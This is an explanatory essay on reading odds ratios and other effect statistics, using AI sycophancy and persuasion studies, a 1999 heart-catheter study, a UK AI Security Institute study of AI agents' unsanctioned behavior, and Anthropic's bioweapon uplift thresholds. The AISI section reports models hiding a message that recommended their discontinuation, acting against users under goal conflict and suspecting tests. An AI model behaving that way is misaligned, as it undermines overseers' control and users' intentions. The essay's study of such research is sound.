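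The test with doubtful assumptions used statements such as "I still believe he was my soulmate", for which the researchers had no human answers. They set the baseline at 50%, as if people would accept half the assumptions, and also reported results for a baseline of zero. GPT-5 scores 11 points higher than GPT-4o with either baseline, but that is 32% higher when the baseline is 50% (0.45 against 0.34) and only 13% higher when it is zero (0.95 against 0.84). Counting challenges instead makes the change look larger still, because GPT-5 questioned 69% fewer assumptions than GPT-4o (5% against 16%).

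In the counts from the *Sycophantic AI* study, GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved at nearly the same rate when they took a side in response to requests for advice (91.3% and 90.9%). But GPT-5 took a side about twice as often, so it explicitly approved in 39% of all its answers, compared with 19% for GPT-4o. On the statements about harmful acts, GPT-4o explicitly approved more often, in 15% of its answers compared with 4% for GPT-5.

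## GPT-4's 81% higher odds of persuading a debate opponent

Like Cheng and colleagues' study of AI advisers, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used people as the baseline, but it reported its main result in odds. People who debated GPT-4 when it had personal information about them had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than people who debated another human (95% interval, 26.0% to 160.7%). The article also expresses the result as a share, with GPT-4 the more persuasive debater in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

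The researchers recruited 900 people in the United States and ran 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topics fell into three groups by how strongly people felt about them, which made 12 conditions with 50 debates each.

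Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher rating always meant closer agreement with the opponent.

### One result, two numbers

An 81.2% increase in the odds is an odds ratio of 1.812. To see how this relates to the 64.4%, imagine pairing a participant who debated GPT-4 with one who started from the same opinion but debated a person, then checking which of them ended up closer to the opponent's side. If GPT-4 wins 64.4% of the pairs that don't end in a tie, the human debater wins 35.6%, and 0.644/0.356 is 1.81. In the other direction,

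share of untied pairs = OR/(1 + OR),

where OR is the odds ratio, so the share is 1.812/2.812. Salvi and colleagues offer the 64.4% as an intuitive reading of the odds ratio, not as a count of real pairs. It is therefore no additional evidence that GPT-4 is persuasive.

| Statistic | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 1.81 | 1.26 to 2.61 |
| GPT-4's share of untied pairs | 64.4% | 55.8% to 72.3% |
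| Share minus an even chance (50%) | 14.4 points | 5.8 to 22.3 points |
| Share divided by an even chance | 1.29 | 1.12 to 1.45 |

In this one case, the odds ratio is also an ordinary ratio, because GPT-4 won 1.81 times as many untied pairs as people did.

The conversion is exact only for an outcome with two values, such as agreeing or not agreeing. If the chance of agreeing is p₁ after a debate with GPT-4 and p₀ after a debate with a person, GPT-4 wins a pair with probability p₁(1 − p₀) and loses it with probability p₀(1 − p₁). The ratio of these two probabilities is the odds ratio. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's share of untied pairs is a little lower. With an odds ratio of 1.812, it would be about 62% if the final ratings after debates with people were spread evenly over the five answers.

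Ties are probably common, since there are only five possible answers. If half of all pairs were ties, GPT-4 would win 32.2% of all pairs and the human debater 17.8%, a lead of 14.4 points. With ties excluded, the lead is 28.8 points. The ratio of wins is 1.81 in both cases. A reader who sees "64.4% of the time" without being told that ties are excluded might think that GPT-4 beats people in nearly two out of three pairs, when it could be one in three.

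The average change in opinion was small. The study's working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reports that on a scale from 1 to 5, participants who debated another person moved an average of 0.22 steps away from their opponent's side. Those who debated GPT-4 with personal information moved 0.14 steps toward it. The difference is 0.36 steps, or 9% of the scale's range. A simpler analysis in the journal article gives the same estimate, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. Dividing one average by the other gives −0.64, which has no useful meaning because the two groups moved in opposite directions. Much of GPT-4's advantage came from participants moving away from their human opponents' side. The researchers suspect this happened partly because participants made their own case before reading their opponent's.

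### Why studies report odds ratios

Salvi and colleagues reported odds because they used an ordinal model, which produces them. An ordinal model uses only the order of the ratings. Averaging the ratings would treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which may not be true of opinions. The model divides the scale at four points, between each rating and the next, and estimates the odds that a final rating falls above each point rather than below it. It assumes that debating GPT-4 multiplies these odds by the same factor at all four points, so a single odds ratio can summarize four comparisons.

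Like logistic regression, this model works on the log-odds scale. It adjusts for other influences, such as a participant's initial opinion, by adding a separate effect for each. The sum can be any number, as log-odds can, but a rate must stay between 0 and 100%. Some statisticians also defend odds ratios on principle, partly because they treat an outcome and its opposite symmetrically, as Cummings describes in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*.

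### Turning an odds ratio into a ratio

Zhang and Yu (1998), in *What's the Relative Risk?*, give a formula for converting an odds ratio when the baseline rate, p₀, is known:

ratio = OR/(1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR).

The ratio of the new rate to the baseline rate, p₀, follows from the definition of odds. Multiplying the baseline odds, p₀/(1 − p₀), by the odds ratio gives the new odds. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the new rate, and dividing that rate by p₀ gives the ratio.

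The table applies the formula to GPT-4's odds ratio of 1.812. The baseline is an invented share of people who agree with a human opponent after a debate.

| Baseline rate | Rate with GPT-4 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% | 6.8 points | 1.68 |
| 30% | 43.7% | 13.7 points | 1.46 |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 points | 1.29 |
| 80% | 87.9% | 7.9 points | 1.10 |

"81% more likely" would be wrong in every row, and badly wrong in the last. The odds ratio also limits the difference to 14.8 percentage points at any baseline.

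Zhang and Yu apply the same formula to each end of a confidence interval. Their example compares deaths among very small newborns in two hospitals. After adjustment for how ill the babies were, the odds ratio was 3.27, with an interval from 1.35 to 7.92. With a baseline death rate of 24%, the formula converts this to a ratio of death rates of 2.12, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.98. The calculation treats the baseline as known exactly, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

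The formula is exact for two unadjusted rates but only approximate for an adjusted odds ratio like this one. In one of Zhang and Yu's simulations, the true ratio was 2.0, the adjusted odds ratio was 4.5 and the formula gave 2.3. The formula's estimate was much closer than the odds ratio, but researchers who have the original data can estimate the ratio directly.

### "64.4% more persuasive"

Press coverage of the GPT-4 study mostly went wrong over the share. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* reproduces the publisher's press release, which contains both a correct and an incorrect version. Its first sentence says that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans "64% of the time", although it leaves out the condition about ties. A later paragraph says that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents". Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* repeated the second version,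 but further down it correctly described the 81.2% as an increase in odds. EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, from the Swiss university where some of the researchers work, avoided the problem by keeping the working paper's phrase "81.7% higher odds". (The estimate changed slightly as the study grew from 820 participants to 900.)

The phrase "64.4% more persuasive" suggests a ratio of 1.64, which doesn't match any result in the study. It understates GPT-4's lead over people, since GPT-4 won 81% more untied pairs than they did, and overstates its lead over chance, which was 29%.

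The study itself also contained an error. The table converts the published odds ratios for all three kinds of opponent, each compared with a human opponent who had no personal information about the participant.

| Opponent | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Share of untied pairs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | 1.81 (1.26 to 2.61) | 64% (56% to 72%) |
| GPT-4 without it | 1.22 (0.84 to 1.77) | 55% (46% to 64%) |
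| Human with personal information | 0.84 (0.58 to 1.23) | 46% (37% to 55%) |

Only the first result is statistically significant, so the study shows that GPT-4 with personal information outperformed people, but it can't establish that the information was the reason. The original article reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrects a calculation error in that comparison. The corrected odds are 48.7% higher with personal information, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. As a share of untied pairs, that is 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%.

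Gizmodo drew a similar inference about the topics on which people held the strongest opinions, writing that there was "no indication" that GPT-4 would do better than a person in a family argument. On those topics, the odds were an estimated 64.2% higher with GPT-4, not far below the overall figure. The interval was much wider, from 14.7% lower to 216.1% higher, because only a third of the debates covered those topics. The result is compatible with no advantage for GPT-4, but also with a larger advantage than it had overall.

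### The heart-catheter study of 1999

A misreading in medicine had much greater consequences. For *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (1999), Schulman, Berlin and colleagues showed 720 doctors videos of actors playing patients with chest pain. The doctors then decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterization, a procedure that examines the heart through a thin tube. The actors wore identical gowns and read from the same scripts, while the researchers varied the patients' race, sex, age and medical details.

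The abstract reported an odds ratio of 0.60 for women compared with men, and the same figure for black patients compared with white patients. It left out the referral rates, which were in a table later in the article. Doctors referred 84.7% of women and 90.6% of men, and also 84.7% of black patients and 90.6% of white patients.

| Statistic | Counting referrals | Counting patients without a referral |
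|---|---|---|
| Rates (women, men) | 84.7%, 90.6% | 15.3%, 9.4% |
| Difference | −5.9 points | +5.9 points |
| Ratio | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| Odds ratio | 0.57 | 1.74 |

The referral rate for women was 6.5% lower than the rate for men, but many news reports misread the odds ratio as meaning that women were "40% less likely" to be referred. A 2007 post on the blog Language Log, quoted in *Science Journalism and How To Present Probabilities*, calculated that if doctors had referred women only 60% as often as men, the rate for women would have been 54%. A trade report, *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), stated that black women received "just 40% of the referrals of white men", which would mean a rate of 36%, less than half the true rate.

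That July, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch published a critique in the same journal. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999), they recommended reporting the actual rates, and ratios of rates instead of odds ratios. They also objected to how the study grouped patients. Doctors had referred white men, black men and white women at the same rate, about 91%, and only black women at a lower rate, which Dartmouth gives as 78% and the averages in the original article imply was 79%. The apparent effects of sex and race both came from averaging black women's 12-point gap with the rates for white women and black men, which made women overall and black patients overall each appear to have a 6-point gap.

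By then, the White House had held meetings and there was talk of congressional hearings, according to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*. The researchers conceded that odds ratios had probably caused confusion, and the journal's editors accepted responsibility for the media's overinterpretation.

The corrected figures still show a disparity. About 21% of black women went without a referral, compared with 9% of white men, which is more than twice the rate. Comparing missed referrals is more relevant if every patient needed catheterization, but Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch questioned whether it was always the best care.

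Researchers often make the same mistake. *Effect size reporting among prominent health journals* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined 400 articles that used odds ratios, from four leading journals. Of the 94 articles that described the size of an effect in words, 54 got it wrong, usually by treating the odds ratio as a ratio of rates. One article described households as "8.3 times more likely" to know about a vaccine if a member had received information at a seminar. Because the baseline rate was 78.2%, the ratio of rates could not have exceeded 1.28, and the formula gives 1.24.

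### Persuasion studies in 2026

Two more recent studies of AI persuasion have main results that don't need to be converted from odds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a ratio, so its practical importance depends on how much the canvassers raised.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports its effects in percentage points. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy for eight weeks and moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The difference of 20 points is more reliable than the ratio of 21, because if the covert effect were half a point larger or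 smaller, the difference would change by only half a point, but the ratio would become 14 or 42.

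## The UK AI Security Institute's odds ratios for unsanctioned behavior

Salvi and colleagues reported odds ratios because their statistical model produced them, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, chose them on principle for a study it released in April 2026. In that study, *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) call odds ratios "a more principled and informative way" to measure effects on behavior than differences between rates. They investigate what makes AI agents act against people's wishes, mostly by comparing changes in rates. For example, they examine whether a conflict of goals affects behavior more than an instruction does, and whether it affects newer models more than older ones. Which change appears larger can depend on the statistic used.

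### Twelve factors in eleven environments

The researchers built 11 simulated workplaces that each gave a model an opportunity for unsanctioned behavior, meaning an action that violates norms or human intentions. In one, a model sorting a chief executive's messages could hide one that recommended discontinuing the model. In another, called GPU Procurement, a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counted as unsanctioned. GPT-5 judged whether the behavior occurred, using a written description of it for each workplace.

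The researchers varied 12 factors in these environments, setting each one randomly and independently for every run. They call six of them strategic because theories of AI misalignment predict that these would matter to an agent with its own goals. Examples are whether the model's goal conflicts with the humans' goals, whether the company plans to replace the model and whether anyone will review its actions. The six non-strategic factors include the date of the scenario and explicit instructions, such as an instruction not to do anything the user would not want. The study covered 23 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The judge found unsanctioned behavior in 132,669 of 628,653 runs, or 21%.

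To separate the effects of the factors, the researchers used logistic regression:

log-odds of unsanctioned behavior = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂.

The intercept, b, is a starting level with a separate value for each pair of model and environment. Each c depends on the value of one factor. Switching goal conflict on changes one of the c's, and raising e to the power of that change gives the odds ratio for goal conflict. When the researchers pooled several models, they let the intercepts differ between models but assumed the c's were the same for all of them. The analysis is Bayesian, so the researchers started with a prior, which describes which values are plausible before anyone has seen the data, and updated it with the results of the runs.

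The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with the humans' goals, telling the model to avoid misaligned actions, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behavior. That balance showed no clear trend as models became more capable, but the researchers found some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to goal conflict.

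### The argument for odds ratios

Järviniemi and colleagues point out that rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points, although the first is a much larger relative change. The odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.17, respectively. They also list four changes that they think a good measure should treat as roughly equal. The table adds the other statistics.

| Change | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
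|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 points | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| 33% to 50% | 17 points | 1.52 | 2.03 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 points | 1.02 | 2.04 |

The ratio works as well as the odds ratio for the 1% to 5% example, but the two differ at high rates. A rise from 96% to 98% gives a ratio of only 1.02 but an odds ratio of about 2, because the share of runs in which the model behaves acceptably halves from 4% to 2%.

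The study's design is another reason to avoid differences. The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of the environments. They revised the environments until it appeared, which in some cases took around a dozen attempts, and gave more runs to the conditions they expected to provoke it. The rates therefore depend heavily on how the researchers built the tests. These choices would not affect a measure of a factor's effect that stayed the same at any starting rate. Whether the odds ratio is such a measure depends on how the models behave, not only on arithmetic.

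### Two rates against two changes

When only two rates are compared, the difference, ratio and odds ratio always put them in the same order. Suppose both rates are strictly between 0 and 100%, and p<sub>A</sub> is greater than p<sub>B</sub>. Then the difference p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub> is positive and the ratio p<sub>A</sub>/p<sub>B</sub> is above 1. Model A's odds, p<sub>A</sub>/(1 − p<sub>A</sub>), have a larger numerator and a smaller denominator than model B's, so the odds ratio is also above 1.

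There is no such guarantee for two changes. Suppose one model's refusal rate on dangerous requests rises from 98% to 99%, and another's rises from 50% to 60%.

| Statistic | 98% to 99% | 50% to 60% | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1 point | 10 points | 50% to 60% |
| Ratio of refusal rates, after to before | 1.01 | 1.20 | 50% to 60% |
| Ratio of failure rates, before to after | 2.00 | 1.25 | 98% to 99% |
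| Odds ratio | 2.02 | 1.50 | 98% to 99% |

The two ratios conflict because, as with the biology prompts, a ratio depends on which outcome researchers count. The difference and the odds ratio don't have that problem, but they also conflict with each other.

Each statistic measures distance on its own scale. The difference uses the rates directly, the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between their logarithms, and the logarithm of the odds ratio is the difference between their log-odds. All three scales keep rates in the same order, but they stretch different parts of the range. On the log-odds scale, a small change near a rate p is multiplied by about 1/[p(1 − p)]. This factor is 4 when p is 50% and about 101 when p is 1% or 99%, so a small change at 1% or 99% counts roughly 25 times as much as the same change at 50%.

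### Effects that vanish on another scale

Psychologists ran into this problem when studying interactions in memory, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment that tests people's recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall drops further in one condition, but this does not establish that people forget faster there, because the theory concerns the quality of the information in memory, and the share of correct answers may not rise in a straight line with it. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two. Under two of them, the condition with the larger drop in recall also lost more information, under the third both conditions lost the same amount, and under the fourth the other condition lost more. Under all four, the same condition produced better memory and memory declined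 over time, because those conclusions depend only on the order of the rates.

An interaction is removable if some change of scale that keeps the order of the results can make it disappear. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) borrows an example from Loftus to show how scale matters. On a 100-kilometer trip, driving 10 kilometers an hour faster saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40, but only about 14 if it is 60. Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed psychologists with a questionnaire, examined textbooks and reviewed published articles, and concluded that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of the issue 33 years after Loftus's article. Some have since taken it up. For example, *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep*, a more recent memory study, advises caution with any removable interaction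 in the share of items recalled, even a statistically significant one.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also describe a case where an interaction is bound to appear. After a long enough delay, people remember almost nothing however well they learned the material, so a large initial gap between two groups has to shrink. The gap between two models' rates also shrinks when safety training brings both rates close to zero. If the rates fall from 40% and 20% to 4% and 2%, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, although the training cut both rates tenfold.

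Two kinds of interaction remain under any change of scale that keeps rates in the same order. In the first, a factor raises the rate in one group and lowers it in the other. In the second, the range of one change contains the range of the other and extends beyond it. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment on broken promises, for example, the earlier version of o3 had rates of 24% and 40%. Both lie between the later version's 9% and 87%, so the later version's gap is larger on every such scale. The changes from 98% to 99% and from 50% to 60% don't overlap, so a researcher can make either one the larger change by choosing the scale.

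Järviniemi and colleagues analyzed each pair of model and environment separately. In 92% of the cases with a statistically significant effect, goal instructions and goal conflict raised unsanctioned behavior. This result does not depend on the choice of odds ratios, because it concerns only the direction of the effect. The finding that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict can depend on that choice, because it is an interaction between conflict and capability. If the more capable models started from lower rates, the same rise in percentage points would give them larger odds ratios.

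### Dispositions and incidents

The best reason to use the log-odds scale comes from an assumption about how a disposition produces behavior. Suppose that on each run a model has a fixed tendency toward an action, plus some random variation, and takes the action when the total passes a threshold. A goal conflict adds a fixed amount to the tendency. This pushes more runs over the threshold when many were already close to it than when nearly all were far below it, so the same change in disposition can raise a rate by 1 percentage point or by 17. If the random variation follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the addition multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting rate.

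This suits the team's purpose. In a personal post about the study, *methodology for inferring propensities of llms*, one of the researchers writes that much work shows that safety training can fail, but that learning why models misbehave is harder. That requires inferring hidden properties of a model from its behavior, and a count of incidents in an artificial test reveals little about those properties.

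But the logistic curve is an assumption, and a similar curve can give a different answer. If the variation is normally distributed instead, the rise from 98% to 99% takes a shift of 0.27 standard deviations, nearly the same as the 0.25 for the rise from 50% to 60%. On the log-odds scale, the first shift is 1.7 times as large as the second. If the second model's rate had risen to 61%, its change would have been the larger of the two under the normal curve but still the smaller on the log-odds scale. Loftus noted that knowing only that a curve is S-shaped does not help a researcher interpret removable interactions.

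The researchers checked how well their logistic regression fits for a few selected pairs of AI model and environment. They repeated the same configurations 30 times to estimate how much of the variation in behavior any function of the factors could explain. On average, the regression explained roughly half of that amount, even after they added factors specific to each environment. The fit varied widely, and the 12 main factors alone often explained much less. So, in at least some cases, the effects of the factors do not simply add up on the log-odds scale.

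Operators and others who have to deal with the consequences also need the difference in rates. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% both add 40 incidents per 1,000 runs, even if they have different implications for the model's behavior. Ranking risks by odds ratio can direct attention to the wrong one. The rise from 1% to 5% has an odds ratio of 5.2, while a rise from 50% to 75% has an odds ratio of only 3 but adds 250 incidents per 1,000 runs.

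An odds ratio can still help predict incidents if it stays the same in real use and the baseline rate there is known. With a baseline of one incident in 100,000 runs, an odds ratio of 1.5 would add one incident per 200,000 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to real use, because they designed the environments to bring out the behavior and some models noticed they were being tested.

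### Does an odds ratio of 2 double the rate?

To explain their main chart, the researchers write that a 2:1 odds ratio "loosely" corresponds to a doubling of the rate. The institute's public summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, treats 1.5:1 similarly, saying that goal instructions and goal conflict changed rates "by roughly a factor of 1.5". Zhang and Yu's formula gives the size of the error from treating an odds ratio as a ratio of rates.

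| Baseline rate | Rate with odds ratio 1.5 | Ratio | Rate with odds ratio 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.49 | 2.0% | 1.98 |
| 5% | 7.3% | 1.46 | 9.5% | 1.90 |
| 21% | 28.5% | 1.36 | 34.7% | 1.65 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 1.20 | 66.7% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 1.03 | 94.7% | 1.05 |

Unsanctioned behavior was often too common in this study for the approximation to work. The study paired 23 models with 11 environments. In 32 of the 253 pairs, according to the published counts, the model took the unsanctioned action in more than half of its runs, and a rate above 50% cannot double. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, took the unsanctioned action in 92% of its runs in one of the email environments. At the overall rate of 21%, an odds ratio of 1.5 means the rate rises by 36%, or 7.5 percentage points. The summary's error is in the same direction as the newspapers' misreading of the heart-catheter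 study, but much smaller.

An odds ratio near 2 can also sound less important than it is. The researchers were surprised that goal conflicts and threats had "only a 2:1 (or smaller) effect" on how often Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models suspected a test. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed at least some suspicion in 30% of the transcripts the team checked. An odds ratio of 2 would raise a baseline of 30% to 46%, or 16 more suspicious runs in every 100.

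### Why odds ratios do not average

A study with 11 environments has to combine their results, and odds ratios combine in unexpected ways. Suppose a goal conflict raises the rate of unsanctioned behavior from 10% to 50% in one environment and from 50% to 90% in another, with equal numbers of runs in each.

| Environment | Without conflict | With conflict | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
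| First | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Second | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Both together | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 2.3 | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 in each environment but 5.4 overall. No weighted average of the separate odds ratios could be 5.4, because any average of 9 and 9 is 9. Statisticians call the odds ratio noncollapsible for this reason. The overall difference and ratio do lie within the range of those for the separate environments.

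The odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratio within each subgroup even when the groups being compared are balanced. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* gives the example of an infinitely large randomized trial in which a quarter of the patients are men. A drug raises the rate of an outcome from 50% to 75% in men and from 25% to 50% in women. The odds ratio is 3 for each sex but 2.83 for all patients combined.

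*Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains the effect with geometry. Each environment is a point on a graph, with the rate without conflict on the horizontal axis and the rate with conflict on the vertical axis. Combining two environments of equal size gives the point halfway between them. Points with the same difference lie on a straight line, as do points with the same ratio. Points with the same odds ratio lie on a curve that bulges away from the diagonal, where the odds ratio is 1. The point halfway between two points on that curve falls between the curve and the diagonal, so its odds ratio is closer to 1. In the example, an odds ratio of 9 would raise a baseline of 30% to 79%, but the combined rate with conflict is only 70%.

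An odds ratio therefore depends on what else a researcher includes in the analysis. *Making apples from oranges* notes that even in an ideal randomized trial, however large, the odds ratio for the treatment changes when another variable that predicts the outcome is added to the logistic regression. Järviniemi and colleagues gave each pair of model and environment its own intercept, so their odds ratios describe the effect of a factor within a pair. Another team could run the same tests and observe identical behavior, but get smaller odds ratios by leaving out those intercepts.

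The study also varied details specific to each environment, such as how theatrical a security alert sounded. Some of these details had large effects, but the main analysis did not include them. If the effects add on the log-odds scale, including these details would push the odds ratios for the 12 main factors further from 1, even though the researchers assigned everything at random.

### When one condition has almost no events

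The odds ratios for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are too large to fit on the study's chart of goal-conflict effects by model. The researchers traced especially large effects to GPU Procurement, where these models almost never took the unsanctioned action without a goal conflict. The odds ratio divides the odds of that action with a conflict by the odds without one, so its denominator is close to zero.

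The published counts allow a rough estimate of the same effects in percentage points. About 75% of runs included a goal conflict. If every unsanctioned action in GPU Procurement came from one of those runs, the rates were approximately as follows.

| Model | Unsanctioned actions | All runs | Estimated rate with conflict | Rate without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1,522 | 2,569 | 79% | about 0 |
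| Sonnet 4.5 | 1,326 | 2,498 | 71% | about 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 344 | 2,420 | 19% | about 0 |

In percentage points, goal conflict raised the rate of unsanctioned behavior about four times as much for Haiku and Sonnet as for Opus. A reader could learn little about this gap from the odds ratios, because all three depend mainly on how close the rate without conflict is to zero.

Suppose a model takes the unsanctioned action in 70% of 1,875 runs with a conflict and in 1 of 625 runs without one. The odds ratio is 1,456, but if the model took the action in 2 of the 625 runs instead, the ratio would halve to 727. If it took the action in none of them, an ordinary logistic regression would have no finite estimate, because a larger odds ratio would always fit the data slightly better.

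The prior keeps a Bayesian estimate finite, but it also partly determines that estimate. Järviniemi and colleagues gave each value of a factor a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a factor with two values, such as goal conflict, this gives a 95% prior probability that the odds ratio is between 1/16 and 16. In a simplified version of their analysis with only that factor, the invented counts of 70% against zero give a most probable odds ratio of about 470. Doubling the standard deviation of the factor's prior raises it to about 1,600. The effect is very large under both priors, but the two estimates of its size differ more than threefold.

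Because of these extreme effects, the study's evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict comes largely from one environment, GPU Procurement. The researchers repeated their analysis without four environments, including GPU Procurement, where it was debatable whether the behavior was against human intentions. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable half of the models, and most other effects barely changed. In GPU Procurement, the Claude models often asked the user to clarify the request before sending the email, which may have been a sensible response to a tense situation. Reporting percentage points would not remove the dependence on this environment, since a 71-point effect in one of 11 environments adds more than 6 points to the average by itself.

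The published counts show no unsanctioned behavior under any condition in 74 of the 253 pairs. Such a pair contributes almost nothing to the estimated effects, because a very low intercept fits its zeros whatever effects the factors have. Among the six models in the most capable group, GPT-5 took unsanctioned actions in only one environment, Opus 4.5 in two, and GPT-5.2 and o3 in four each. Any odds ratio for one of these models describes the few environments where it misbehaved.

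The researchers left six of the 23 models out of their chart of strategic and non-strategic factors because they had limited evidence on these models and the results would "largely reflect merely our choice of priors". They kept a model only if there was at least a 95% probability that the factors improved predictions of its behavior. The finding that strategic factors account for between 30% and 70% of the explained behavior in most models therefore covers only the other 17.

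### Comparing effects across models

Ratios have a similar problem when models start from different rates, as Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, explain. They asked ten language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and measured how much the models relied on shortcuts, such as the order in which the question named the rivers. For each shortcut, they divided a model's accuracy when the shortcut pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one. If p₀ is the accuracy without the shortcut's help and Δ is the gain in percentage points, then

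ratio = 1 + Δ/p₀.

The same gain produces a larger ratio for a model with a lower baseline, so Lehmann and colleagues warn readers not to compare ratios between models. One of the effects they measure is the advantage a model has when its own estimates of the two lengths, or other quantities, are in the right order. In their discussion, they still say that this effect "grows in importance with scale", citing ratios of around 1.5 for the largest models. They note that baselines for this comparison differ greatly between models, so readers can't tell from the ratios alone how much of the growth comes from a larger gain and how much from a smaller denominator.

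Replacing ratios with odds ratios would not settle such comparisons. Suppose a shortcut raises one model's accuracy from 40% to 55% and another's from 80% to 95%. Both gain 15 points. The ratio of new to old accuracy is larger for the weaker model (1.38 versus 1.19), but the odds ratio is larger for the stronger one (4.75 versus 1.83).

Järviniemi and colleagues likewise say that their findings about differences between models are not conclusive, partly because the models' rates of unsanctioned behavior differ so much. In a footnote to the personal post, their team member suggests that researchers often do best to "simply report their raw observations" when a model of the data would be much too simple. For goal conflict, the raw observations are each model's counts of runs and unsanctioned actions in each environment, with and without the conflict. The team has released its transcripts, so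 other researchers can calculate these counts and test whether the trend with capability also appears in percentage points.

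## A ratio as a safety threshold in Anthropic's biology trials

In May 2025, Anthropic used a ratio to help decide how strictly to guard a new model, and the highest value it considered acceptable was 2.8. The difference between 2.7 and 2.9, which matters little for an odds ratio in a research paper, could therefore affect the decision. The ratio came from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the trial, a written planning exercise about biological weapons.

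Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days for the exercise. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the results with a detailed rubric.

| Group | Mean score | Difference from control | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
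| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. A ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit and released the model with stricter safeguards.

### Two lines that no score could reach

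Like a rate, a mean score has a ceiling. If the highest possible score is 100% and the control group scored 25%, perfect scores from everyone who used Opus 4 would have given a ratio of 4, below the upper threshold of 5. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two groups' mean scores, it could have been at most 0.75, which is also below its upper threshold.

Two researchers at Epoch AI noticed the problem within weeks. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, asked whether a ratio of 5 implied a score of 125%, and noted that the card does not specify the range of possible scores. They also suggested another definition of raw uplift:

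(assisted score − control score)/assisted score.

This formula equals 1 − 1/ratio, so a raw uplift of 0.8 would mean a ratio of 5, and the second threshold would be redundant. Opus 4's raw uplift is 0.38 if it is a simple difference and 0.60 by this formula. The maximum possible raw uplift is 0.75 either way.

With a control score of 20% or less, a model could in principle have reached the upper thresholds. The thresholds' origin in real-world risk may explain why they didn't fit. Anthropic writes that written exercises are much weaker proxies for that risk, but that it used a similar threshold for them to be conservative. The small chance that a real attempt succeeds can rise fivefold, but a rubric score of 25% can't, because it would have to reach 125%.

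### The same score with a different control group

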